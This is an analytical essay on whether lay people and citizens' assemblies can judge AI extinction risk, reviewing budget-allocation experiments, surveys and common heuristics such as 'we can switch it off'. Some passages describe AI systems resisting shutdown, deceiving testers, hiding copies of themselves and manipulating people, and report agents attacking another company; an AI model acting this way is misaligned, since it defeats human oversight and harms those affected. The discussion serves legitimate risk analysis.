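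In her 2013 article, she describes her case as "purely a priori", resting on an ideal type of democratic deliberation, so she cannot use it to answer a factual charge such as Caplan's. In the later review, she and Sakai go further and say that she and Brennan may each be partly right, on different kinds of question.

### Democratising the study of existential risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study global catastrophes, apply these ideas to human extinction. They object that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars with unusual views about the far future has come to dominate the study of existential risk. They want a more varied field, and they want deliberative assemblies of citizens to consider its policy recommendations before anyone acts on them. One of their three reasons is that democracy improves judgment, for which they cite Hong and Page, and Landemore.

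They report Hong and Page as showing that a diverse group is more accurate than a less diverse one, even if its members are individually less accurate. They conclude that a more varied field would better predict how extinction might happen and find better ways to prevent it. The theorem can support only the claim about prevention, because it is about searching for good solutions, not the accuracy of forecasts. Their summary also leaves out the capability condition. This omission matters little for a more varied group of scholars, who have presumably all studied the subject, but a good deal for an assembly drawn from the whole public.

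Hong and Page's model fits another part of Cremer and Kemp's argument better, though Cremer and Kemp do not connect the two. They note that the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* treats AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century and accepts that slowing its development could help. Yet Ord recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than moratoria, transparency rules or surveys of citizens. Cremer and Kemp attribute this to a belief, common in the field, that nobody can stop a powerful technology. Their counterexample is the 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on it. In Hong and Page's terms, scholars who share this belief all overlook the option of a halt, and a citizen without it could move the discussion to that option. In the invented example, moving to a halt would help only if the chance of catastrophe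 were above 20%.

Cremer and Kemp also see democracy as a safeguard, because voters are unlikely to accept a risk that could kill them and citizens are often more cautious than their governments. They cite weak public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change, and mention the complaint that citizens are far too cautious about genetically modified crops and nuclear power. But caution improves decisions only where the danger is real. A member who always calls for a halt clears every floor when the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but none when it is 1%. Cremer and Kemp also point out that democracies prevent famines, but a famine is visible while it is happening, and voters can punish a government for one at the next election.

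The safeguard is more convincing against extreme remedies. Cremer and Kemp doubt that ordinary citizens would ever agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a vast future civilisation, a trade that some expected-value arguments could support. To reject it, citizens would only need to recognise that it is terrible, which they could do without knowing the chance of an AI catastrophe or finding a better policy.

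## How well do lay people do when the risks are spelled out for them?

Nobody can score a citizens' assembly on the chance of an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the true figure. In an experiment, however, researchers can state the chances and calculate the value of every answer. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) did this in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* and analysed the answers of 2,072 American volunteers. Their tasks described dangers only by numbers and were not about AI in particular, but the answers are probably the nearest thing to a measured limit of lay judgment on human extinction.

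### A budget and three dangers

Each participant played the director of an organisation that tries to prevent human extinction, with a hypothetical $100 million to divide among three independent dangers. For each danger, the participant saw its probability and how far that probability would fall if the whole budget went to it. The aim was to minimise the chance that at least one of the three would happen.

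Humanity has to survive all three dangers, so the chances of surviving each one multiply. Let sᵢ be the chance of surviving danger i if nobody spends anything, aᵢ the amount that the whole budget would add to that chance (its "addressability"), and vᵢ the share of the budget that the danger receives. The overall chance of survival is

`S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)`, where the three shares add up to 1.

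Because the chances of surviving each catastrophe are multiplied together, a small improvement against the deadliest one can be worth more than a large improvement against another. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2% (4% × 80%).

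They prove that the best allocation depends only on the ratio cᵢ = sᵢ/aᵢ, which they call complacency. A low ratio means that a danger is likely to kill everyone, that money does a lot against it, or both. The director should spend on the danger with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, she should fund both dangers and keep their ratios equal, and so on until the money runs out. If she ends up funding k dangers, each of them gets

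`vᵢ = 1/k + (c̄ − cᵢ)`,

where c̄ is the average ratio of those k dangers.

Suppose the baseline chances of surviving dangers A, B and C are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and spending the whole budget on one danger would raise its chance by 0.3, 0.3 or 0.15, respectively. The ratios of baseline to gain are 0.67, 1.67 and 5.33, so A comes first because its ratio is lowest.

| Use of the budget | Survive A | Survive B | Survive C | Survive all three |
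|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Even split | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.153 |
| All on A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| All on B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.128 |
| All on C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The best choice is to spend everything on A. This raises A's ratio to 1.67, the same as B's, so the budget runs out just as money would start to do as much good on B as on A. If spending the whole budget on B would add 0.4 to the chance of surviving it, B's ratio would be 1.25, and the best split would give 79% to A and 21% to B.

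### What people did with the money

Elga and colleagues ran their first experiment in November 2023. They recruited 1,199 people and analysed responses from the 783 who finished it and passed a catch trial, a question that checks whether participants understood the task. Each person did six of the 120 tasks, so about 39 people answered each one.

On average, participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is 0 when one danger gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get the same. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, and the participants' allocations averaged 1.03. For comparison, a split of 68%, 22% and 10% has an entropy of 0.83, and one of 50%, 30% and 20% has 1.03.

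Part of this gap may come from averaging. Elga and colleagues analyse the average allocation for each task, so if half the participants put everything on A and half put everything on B, the average looks like a careful compromise. For the same reason, the published averages give little information about how badly the worst individuals did, which is what matters for a floor.

People gave more money to dangers where it would do more good, as they should have. They responded much less to how deadly a danger was. When Elga and colleagues sorted the dangers into six bands by baseline chance of survival, the band with the lowest chance got too little money and the next four got too much.

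Still, the average allocations correlated at 0.74 with the best ones, so people were far from guessing. A simple model in which they weigh deadliness and addressability separately, instead of taking the ratio, fits people's answers better, with a correlation of 0.84. With the weights that Elga and colleagues fitted to the first experiment, this model allocates about 45% to A, 37% to B and 19% to C in the example above. That gives a 0.169 chance of survival, which is 84% of the best possible.

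### Did clearer numbers help?

In January 2024, Elga and colleagues gave the same 120 tasks to new participants in two new versions. One described each danger by the chance of avoiding it, and 797 people passed its catch trial. The other also showed the factor by which spending the whole budget on a danger would multiply that chance. In the example, the factors are 2.5 for A, 1.6 for B and 1.19 for C, so participants could easily see which danger had priority.

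Neither version improved people's allocations. The average allocations in the two versions correlated at 0.83 and 0.90 with those in the first experiment, and they matched the best allocations less closely than before (a correlation of 0.52, down from 0.74). The multiplying factor also seems to have confused people, since 59% of participants in that version failed the catch trial, compared with about a third in the other two. This left only 492 participants in that version for the analysis.

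One of the statistical tests that Elga and colleagues report here could not have found a difference between the versions. It compared the average share of the budget in each version, and three shares of one budget always average a third, so the p-value was 1.00. Their regression designed for shares that add up to 1 is better evidence, and it also found no significant effect of wording.

Practice and real money do not seem to solve the problem. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, a preprint, describes a 100-round game in which a player can lose all her winnings and be eliminated. The risk in each round is 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and she can halve it by paying £0.02. Someone who faced the lowest risk every time and never paid would have an 8% chance of finishing. Players spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and they were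 eliminated more often than they would have been with the best strategy.

An earlier set of experiments found what looks like the opposite mistake. In *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022), participants won a bonus only if two independent events both happened, and they could raise the chance of one of the events by repeatedly typing two letters. Improving either event would raise the chance of winning by the same amount, but people did the typing 59% of the time when it improved the less likely event and 49% when it improved the likelier one. They still preferred to improve the less likely event when improving the other would have helped more, and also when the screen showed the overall chance of winning.

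People gave too little money to the deadliest danger in one set of experiments and too much attention to the weakest link in the other. A tendency to balance things might explain both errors, since it would lead people to even out the money when they divide a budget and the chances when they pick one improvement. Lewis and colleagues doubt that this explains their results but do not rule out that it contributes. Whatever the cause, the direction of the error seems to depend on how the choice is presented, so a person may have different stopping points on the same problem.

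Elga and colleagues suggest offering people a few complete budgets, each labelled with its overall risk, instead of asking them to compare individual projects. One of Lewis and colleagues' experiments gives this some support. When people chose which event to improve, 64% picked the less likely one, but when they chose between the two resulting lotteries, they split 50–50. The bias disappeared, but because the two lotteries were equally good, we don't know whether people would have recognised a better one.

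An assembly could also average its members' budgets. Suppose one member puts everything on A, another everything on B and another everything on C. These budgets give survival chances of 0.2, 0.128 and 0.095. Averaging them produces an even split, which gives a chance of 0.153. Under Elga and colleagues' formula, an averaged budget is never worse than the worst member's. But the participants' average budgets in these experiments were too even, so averaging would not remove their main mistake.

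### How bad can an even split be?

Splitting the money evenly exaggerates the participants' main mistake, and it is simple enough that we can calculate its worst case. The calculation below is our own, but it uses Elga and colleagues' formula.

With three dangers, an even split always achieves at least a third of the best possible chance of survival. To see why, count the dangers to which the best allocation gives more than a third of the budget:

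- If there is one, the even split gives that danger at least a third as much money, so the chance of surviving it is at least a third as high. The other two get at least as much as before, so they cannot lower the total.
- If there are two, the even split lowers both of their survival chances. Their shares in the best allocation add up to at most 1, so the product of the shares is at most 1/4. The even split gives each a third, and the product of those shares is 1/9. The chance of surviving both is therefore at least (1/9)/(1/4), or 4/9, of what it was.
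- There cannot be three, because their shares would add up to more than 1.

So the worst case is one third, which the even split approaches when one danger is almost certain to kill everyone unless money is spent on it, and spending on the other two has no effect.

A person who always splits the money evenly clears a share floor of one third. She also clears the status-quo floor, because spending always beats doing nothing here, and the random-pick floor, because an even split always does better than the average of all possible splits. The margin over that average is sometimes small. In the example, the even split gets 0.153 and the average is 0.150.

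Some cleverer-sounding rules have no such protection. Elga and colleagues checked whether participants had maximised the sum of the three survival chances instead of their product, which would mean spending the whole budget where it adds the most. Participants' answers did not fit that rule, which can do very badly. Suppose the baseline chances are 0.01, 0.6 and 0.8, and spending the whole budget on one danger would add 0.30, 0.31 or 0.10 respectively. The rule puts everything into the second danger and achieves 5% of the best possible chance of survival, while an even split achieves 43%. As the baseline of 0.01 is lowered towards zero, the percentage the rule achieves also falls towards zero.

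The fraction of the best result that the even split guarantees falls quickly as the number of dangers grows. With n dangers, if the best allocation gives more than an equal share to k of them, the even split achieves at least (k/n)^k of the best result. The guarantee is the smallest value of (k/n)^k over all possible k.

| Number of dangers | Guaranteed share of the best result |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 |
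| 3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | about 1/6 |
| 10 | about 1/39 |
| 20 | about 1/1,550 |

With ten dangers, an even split of the budget does worst when four are almost certain to kill everyone if nothing is spent on them and money cannot affect the other six. The best allocation gives each of the four a quarter of the budget. An even split gives each a tenth, so the chance of surviving each one is 40% of what it could be. The chance of surviving all four is then 0.4⁴, or about 1/39, of what it would be under the best allocation.

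Most people think the world is much safer than it is in such cases. If humanity had at least a 90% chance of surviving each of ten dangers, doing nothing would achieve at least about 35% of the best result, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. In an online exchange, Elga agreed with a commenter that when every survival chance is above 90%, the baseline chances make only a modest difference to where the money should go. For example, if the chances of surviving two dangers are 90% and 99%, a small improvement against the deadlier one is worth only 10% more than an equal improvement against the other.

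Splitting the budget evenly can still waste most of it. In an invented example, the chances of surviving AI, pandemics and asteroids are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and spending the whole budget on one risk would raise its figure by 0.05, 0.01 or 0.001 respectively. The overall chance of survival is 0.846 with no spending, 0.865 with an even split, and 0.893 with everything spent on AI, which is the best choice. The even split achieves 97% of the best chance of survival but only 40% of the possible improvement. The one-third guarantee also holds for the improvement, but a person can look almost perfect when scored on survival and mediocre when scored on improvement.

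### A reminder can change the answer

Elga and colleagues told participants what to aim for, but an assembly would have to decide for itself how bad each outcome is, and people's views on this can shift with the wording of the question. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 British people to compare three outcomes taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Of the 257 people who answered this basic version, 83% ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The more revealing question is which gap is larger, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Schubert and colleagues say people who choose the second gap find extinction "uniquely bad".

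Other groups in the study answered a changed version of the question. Schubert and colleagues also repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among participants who ranked the three outcomes as expected.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
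| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A statement that survivors' descendants will have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the deaths and suffering, which are nearly as great when 80% of people die as when everyone does, and overlook the future that would be lost through extinction.

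Suppose a government can either cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point or cut the chance of an 80% catastrophe by two. Someone who weighs each outcome by its probability should prefer to cut the chance of extinction only if she thinks it is more than twice as bad as the 80% catastrophe, which is what finding it uniquely bad means. Without a prompt, a panel of British people voting in line with these answers would vote about three to one for reducing the risk of the 80% catastrophe. After reading about a wonderful future, it would vote for reducing the risk of extinction by about the same margin.

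The change after the description of a wonderful future need not be a mistake, because it is reasonable for people to use new information about what would be lost if humanity died out. The change after the reminder is harder to defend this way, because the reminder contains only what people already know, that humanity could have a long future if it survives and none if it dies out. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. This may mean that people had not thought about the future until prompted. But the reminder also directs their attention to the future, and Schubert and colleagues did not test a reminder about the victims.

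*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), a short summary of the research, says that lay views on how bad extinction would be "may be relatively unstable", perhaps because the question is hard and most people have not thought about it before. If so, a few days of discussion might produce steadier views. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but this is only weak evidence about what discussion would do.

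People who work on preventing extinction gave much steadier answers. Of those who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad unprompted and 95% did after reading about the wonderful future, though these figures come from only 28 and 37 people respectively. This does not show that they are better judges, because people who do not already hold this view are less likely to choose such work.

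This instability is a problem for the Hong-Page model, which assumes a single shared scale of value. If a paragraph in the briefing pack changes the scale, it also changes which moves count as improvements. A member could then undo her morning's work in the afternoon while following the never-worse rule both times.

Teaching people to weigh risks does not seem to change their priorities much. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, gave some American participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, or multiplying how likely an event is by how bad it would be. Most learned the method, with 85% getting at least two of three practice problems right. Participants then rated whether society should put preventing extinction ahead of things like healthcare and education, on a scale from −3 to +3. The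 trained group averaged −0.69 and the untrained group −0.68. The training did lower the median estimate of how likely extinction is this century from 12% to 5%, though it was meant only to teach the method.

In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of a whole city would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. These participants then gave a lower threshold for human extinction (a median of 9.5% instead of 20%), but their priorities hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, or that participants did not know how to apply what they had learned. People may also care more about those alive now, which is a disagreement about values rather than an error in reasoning.

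### Nobody has these numbers for AI

Participants in Elga and colleagues' tasks knew every danger, its probability, that the dangers were independent, and exactly how much good the money would do. Anyone with a calculator could work out the value of any budget, so one person who thought of spending everything on A could prove to the others that it was best. An assembly on frontier AI could not check proposals this way, so good results on these tasks would not show that its members could judge AI policy.

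Poor results do not show that lay people can't judge AI risks. People who handle decimals badly may still spot a loophole in a testing rule. Elga and colleagues also assume that each extra dollar does as much good as the last, which they acknowledge is usually unrealistic. If the first few million dollars do the most good, spreading the money is a better policy than it appears in their experiments.

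Ignorance also makes the even split more attractive, because the split doesn't depend on any estimates. Suppose, in the example with AI, pandemics and asteroids, nobody knows whether spending the budget on AI would add 0.05 or only 0.001 to the chance of surviving it. Spending everything on AI achieves all of the possible improvement if the figure is 0.05, but only about 11% of it if the figure is 0.001. Spending everything on pandemics achieves 19% in the first case and 100% in the second. The even split achieves about 40% in both.

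But the even split depends on the list. If an assembly lists AI, pandemics and nuclear war, AI gets a third of the money, but if it lists three separate AI dangers alongside pandemics and nuclear war, AI gets 60%, even though the risks are the same. And if the list leaves out a danger that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving, no way of dividing the money among the others can raise the overall chance of survival above 1%.

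## Where do common rules of thumb about AI danger get stuck?

People who have no probabilities to work with often judge AI danger by simple rules, such as "we can always switch it off" or "that's science fiction". In the Hong-Page model, the important features of such a rule are where its user gets stuck and whether somebody with a different rule can move her on.

The most direct evidence on the rules people use is Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The statement, published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in May 2023 and signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why, then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes.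 The sample was not representative, and Rethink Priorities warns that people may have been justifying opinions they held for other reasons. It didn't analyse the comments of those who agreed, so the results show little about the rules that lead people to worry.

The four policies from the earlier invented example (unrestricted release, outside testing, testing with restricted access, and a halt) help compare the rules. Testing with restricted access was the best policy when the chance of catastrophe was 10%, and outside testing was the best when it was 1%.

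### "There will be time to step in"

About 30 of the 342 respondents, or 8.8%, said that AI would stay under human control. Some thought a machine could do only what people had programmed it to do. One, who admitted not fully understanding AI, didn't see why people couldn't just shut off the computer it runs on. Someone who uses this rule gets stuck on unrestricted release, because she expects to be able to act once something goes wrong.

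Most Americans seem to doubt that humans will stay in control. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. They may want the guarantee because they doubt that a switch would work, so the result doesn't show that they rely on one.

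The rule also has more careful defenders. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct their case as an argument from checkpoints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down. Each step gives people a chance to intervene.

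Having several chances helps a lot if they are independent. If each of the five checkpoints had an independent 50% chance of working, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. But if they all depended on people recognising the danger, and people had a 50% chance of doing so, all five would fail half the time.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the four later checkpoints because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and hide copies of itself. This reply depends heavily on their definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually everything, so it will not persuade somebody who expects dangerous systems to be much weaker. Their doubts about the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build, apply more widely. People would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to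 build it, but new abilities have surprised the developers of past models, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, once asked whether humans wouldn't notice a dangerous AI and turn the computers off. To do that, they must know which computers to turn off, and the company running these agents took a week after the attack ended to find out. One incident can't show how common such delays are, and a week may be soon enough if the system does limited damage.

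The rule about builders' fear can help someone who counts on an off switch get unstuck. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, said in September 2026 that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Someone who counts on an off switch should want to know why a person whose job is to provide one doesn't count on it.

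### "Present harms come first"

The most common reason for rejecting the 2023 statement was that other problems mattered more. Among those who disagreed, 36% gave this reason, and many of them named climate change. Younger people gave it more often than older people (43% against 28%). The statement's wording may have encouraged this answer by prompting people to compare AI with nuclear war, so some of them might still support action on AI.

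Even people who expect a catastrophe often put other issues first. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but did not list AI. Because voters could list only two issues, AI could still have come third for many of them.

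Someone who follows the rule of focusing on present harms gets stuck when judging whether the unrestricted release of an AI system risks catastrophe. She may support strict laws against deepfakes or biased hiring software, but these do little about a system that could help someone make a pathogen. Present harms are certain, and people can measure them, try a remedy and see whether it works. But people must prepare for some dangers before any harm appears.

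Critics of the extinction debate also say it draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Separate groups read news headlines about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to, but rated the impact of both about equally. Extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

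In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and people can worry about two things at once, but an assembly with a fixed budget must spend less on one danger to spend more on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their finding also leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulators' attention.

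On those questions, Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the charge of distraction. They think ChatGPT explains the surge in AI investment better than talk of extinction does. They also point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. One of the seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but the bill signings and the veto are public record.

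Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The result helps campaigners choose a message, but it doesn't show that people who respond to messages about jobs and children are better judges of danger.

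Somebody who thinks the danger comes from people misusing AI can persuade this user without asking them to put catastrophe first. Fraud and deepfakes are misuse too, so limiting who can use the most capable systems might reduce them as well as the risk of catastrophe.

### "This is science fiction"

Only 2.9% of those who rejected the statement, about ten people, mentioned science fiction. Some thought worried people had watched too many films, and one said that a topic's popularity in fiction doesn't make it likely to come true. That is correct, but it only removes a bad reason for believing in the danger. The danger could still be real, just as pandemics and nuclear war are real dangers despite the films about them.

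The rule may be more common than the small figure suggests, because people wrote briefly and gave whatever reasons came to mind. Professional writers use it too. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, quotes a *Washington Post* piece that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from thought experiments.

Fiction may also have the opposite effect. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, two speakers say that a century of stories about robot takeovers has taught the public to see a takeover as the natural outcome. If so, the many people who tell pollsters that AI will probably destroy humanity may be repeating a familiar plot. Trippenbach and colleagues add that films give people reference points for a loss of control but also a distorted idea of what AI systems can do. On either account, the rule is useful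 against fears that come from films. But a person who only applies the rule changes nothing, so she too ends up with unrestricted release.

One better way to be sceptical is to break a prediction into steps and examine each one. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) does this with two well-known predictions that superintelligence will destroy humanity or make it obsolete. The steps are an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, then superintelligence, then a lethal conflict between the superintelligence's goals and human ones. A citizen who uses this method can say which step she doubts, and others can bring evidence about that step.

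The rule also covers less than its users tend to assume. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to extinction, and one of them, through accidents and misuse, doesn't require a machine to rebel. They cite research showing that an AI system designed to find medicines could easily be used to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. A person who worries about misuse can therefore help someone who relies on the rule move past it without first persuading her that robots might revolt.

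### "Change will go on at the pace I have seen"

Among those who rejected the statement, 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. One was not worried because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take down a text message. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". The most common combination of reasons, given by 7.9% of the 342, was that AI was not a threat yet and that there were other priorities.

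Recent experience is weaker evidence about rare events than the 1984 example suggests, though it is often a good guide and has proved many early predictions about AI wrong. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe had been 2% throughout, there would still have been a 45% chance of going 39 years without one. The computers of 1984 were also far too weak to be dangerous, so most of those years provide little evidence about what more capable systems would do.

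The rule also fails when growth compounds. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every year and has gone from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Someone who expects it to keep rising by 4 a year, as it did last year, predicts 28 in five years. If the doubling continues, it will be 256. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments in which even highly educated people who knew of this bias underestimated exponential growth. The paper's purpose matters here too, because Trippenbach and colleagues use the bias to explain why the public doesn't share their view of AI. Growth can also level off, and then someone who assumes endless doubling makes the larger error.

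In February 2026, majorities of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, according to its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In a Fox News poll the month before, 59% said AI was moving too quickly and 33% thought the pace was right, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Calling the pace too fast is a judgment about whether society can keep up, and somebody who thinks so can still underestimate next year's systems. In the same poll, 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

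Rethink Priorities was struck that many people treated "not yet" as a complete argument for doing nothing now. Whether it is one depends on how long preparation takes. If the danger is ten years away and preparation takes eight, waiting is reasonable for only two years. People who ignore preparation time will support unrestricted release until the danger is obvious. Someone who listens to AI's builders may persuade them to change their position, because builders work with systems that the public has not seen.

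### "Machines only reason, so they want nothing"

*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports two small experiments that support the first half of this rule. In one, 100 people placed either a typical person or an AI on a nine-point scale from deciding by feeling (1) to deciding by reason (9). The AI averaged 8.35 and the person 4.33. In the other, 101 people rated reliance on reason and reliance on feeling separately, so they could say that an AI or a person relied on both. They still thought that AI relied mostly on reason and people mostly on feeling.

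Neither experiment covered whether an AI can want anything. That question came up among the 5% who told Rethink Priorities that AI was incapable of causing harm. One of them thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because it feels no emotion.

But a machine doesn't need feelings to have an aim. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* quotes the textbook definition of an AI agent as a system that chooses whichever action it expects to do best on a given measure of performance. Swoboda and colleagues describe the resulting worry that almost any task gives a capable system a reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish the task once it is off. A system without emotions could therefore resist its operators, and better reasoning would make it better at resisting.

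A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) suggests that the public lacks this knowledge. Just under half of Americans correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to act to avoid being shut down. The institute campaigns on these dangers, and its own staff decided which answers counted as correct.

This rule leads to a better policy than the previous four. Those who use it tend to see people as the danger, and one respondent feared governments that turn AI on their own citizens far more than any rogue AI. This view gives them a reason to support restricting access to AI and vetting its users. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a similar academic argument, the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI is dangerous only in combination with human recklessness, malice or ignorance, so reducing those makes special work on superintelligence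 largely unnecessary.

One objection to blaming AI danger on human frailty is that if every bad decision about AI counts as frailty, the claim is trivially true and gives no guidance. If only some decisions count, we may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which ones matter. Restricting access is also a weaker policy if the danger lies in the system itself, because vetting users doesn't stop a system from misbehaving while its developer tests it. If restricting access on top of testing prevents no further catastrophes, then at a 10% chance of catastrophe this policy does 60 units of harm instead of 30, and a halt, which does 50, becomes the best of the four policies.

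People who look first at present harms can help here because they are used to asking what a system has done. It is possible to investigate whether an AI has deceived its testers by studying its behaviour, without settling whether machines have feelings.

### "If its builders are afraid, I should be"

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10%. Axios reports that people outside the companies increasingly treated such figures as a safety warning, as if an aircraft maker's head of safety had warned of a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Others saw Hubinger's post as a blunder, or as marketing ahead of a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic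 at $2 trillion.

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The poll also found that 48% supported a pause in AI development and 31% wanted development to continue. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

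The researchers' warnings may not explain these answers, because many people were already worried. In October 2025, 53% told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and in Jain's poll a few months before the resignation, 27% thought extinction likely. The three polls asked different questions, so they don't show a trend. No study has asked lay people whether they worry because the builders do, so the evidence that they use this rule is the weakest of the six. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also cautions that majority opinion is not a good proxy for reality on this question.

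The rule still has merit, because builders know things about their systems that the public doesn't, and a warning about one's own product is more believable than praise for it. How much the warning should change a person's mind depends on how often builders would give it if there were no danger. Suppose they would warn 80% of the time if their systems were going to cause a catastrophe, and 40% of the time if they weren't, because some are mistaken and some want attention. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should then raise it to about 18%. In the invented example, restricted access is still the best policy at 18%, since a halt becomes better only above 20%.

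Someone who uses this rule is likely to go further and settle on a halt, because fear alone gives her no way to compare a halt with milder measures. She also has to choose which experts to follow. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero. Swoboda and colleagues remark about a similar disagreement between Hinton and LeCun that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Someone worried about misuse could persuade her to favor restricted access instead of a halt, which is an improvement if the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

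### How the six rules rate against the floors

The table rates each rule at a 1% and a 10% chance of catastrophe, using the harm figures from the invented example. The status quo is again unrestricted release, and the share floor is 60%.

| Rule | Where its user stops | Random-pick floor | Status-quo floor | Share floor | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There will be time to step in | Unrestricted release (shared trap) | Clears at 1% only | Fails at both | Clears at 1% only | Some people use it, and one company was slow to trace an attack |
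| Present harms come first | Unrestricted release (shared trap) | Clears at 1% only | Fails at both | Clears at 1% only | Many people use it, and warnings of extinction don't displace it |
| This is science fiction | Unrestricted release (shared trap) | Clears at 1% only | Fails at both | Clears at 1% only | A few people use it |
| Change will go on at the pace I have seen | Unrestricted release (shared trap) | Clears at 1% only | Fails at both | Clears at 1% only | Many people say "not yet", and people underestimate compound growth |
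| Machines only reason, so they want nothing | Restricted access | Clears at both | Clears at 10% only | Clears at both | People think AI decides by reason, and a few infer that it is harmless |
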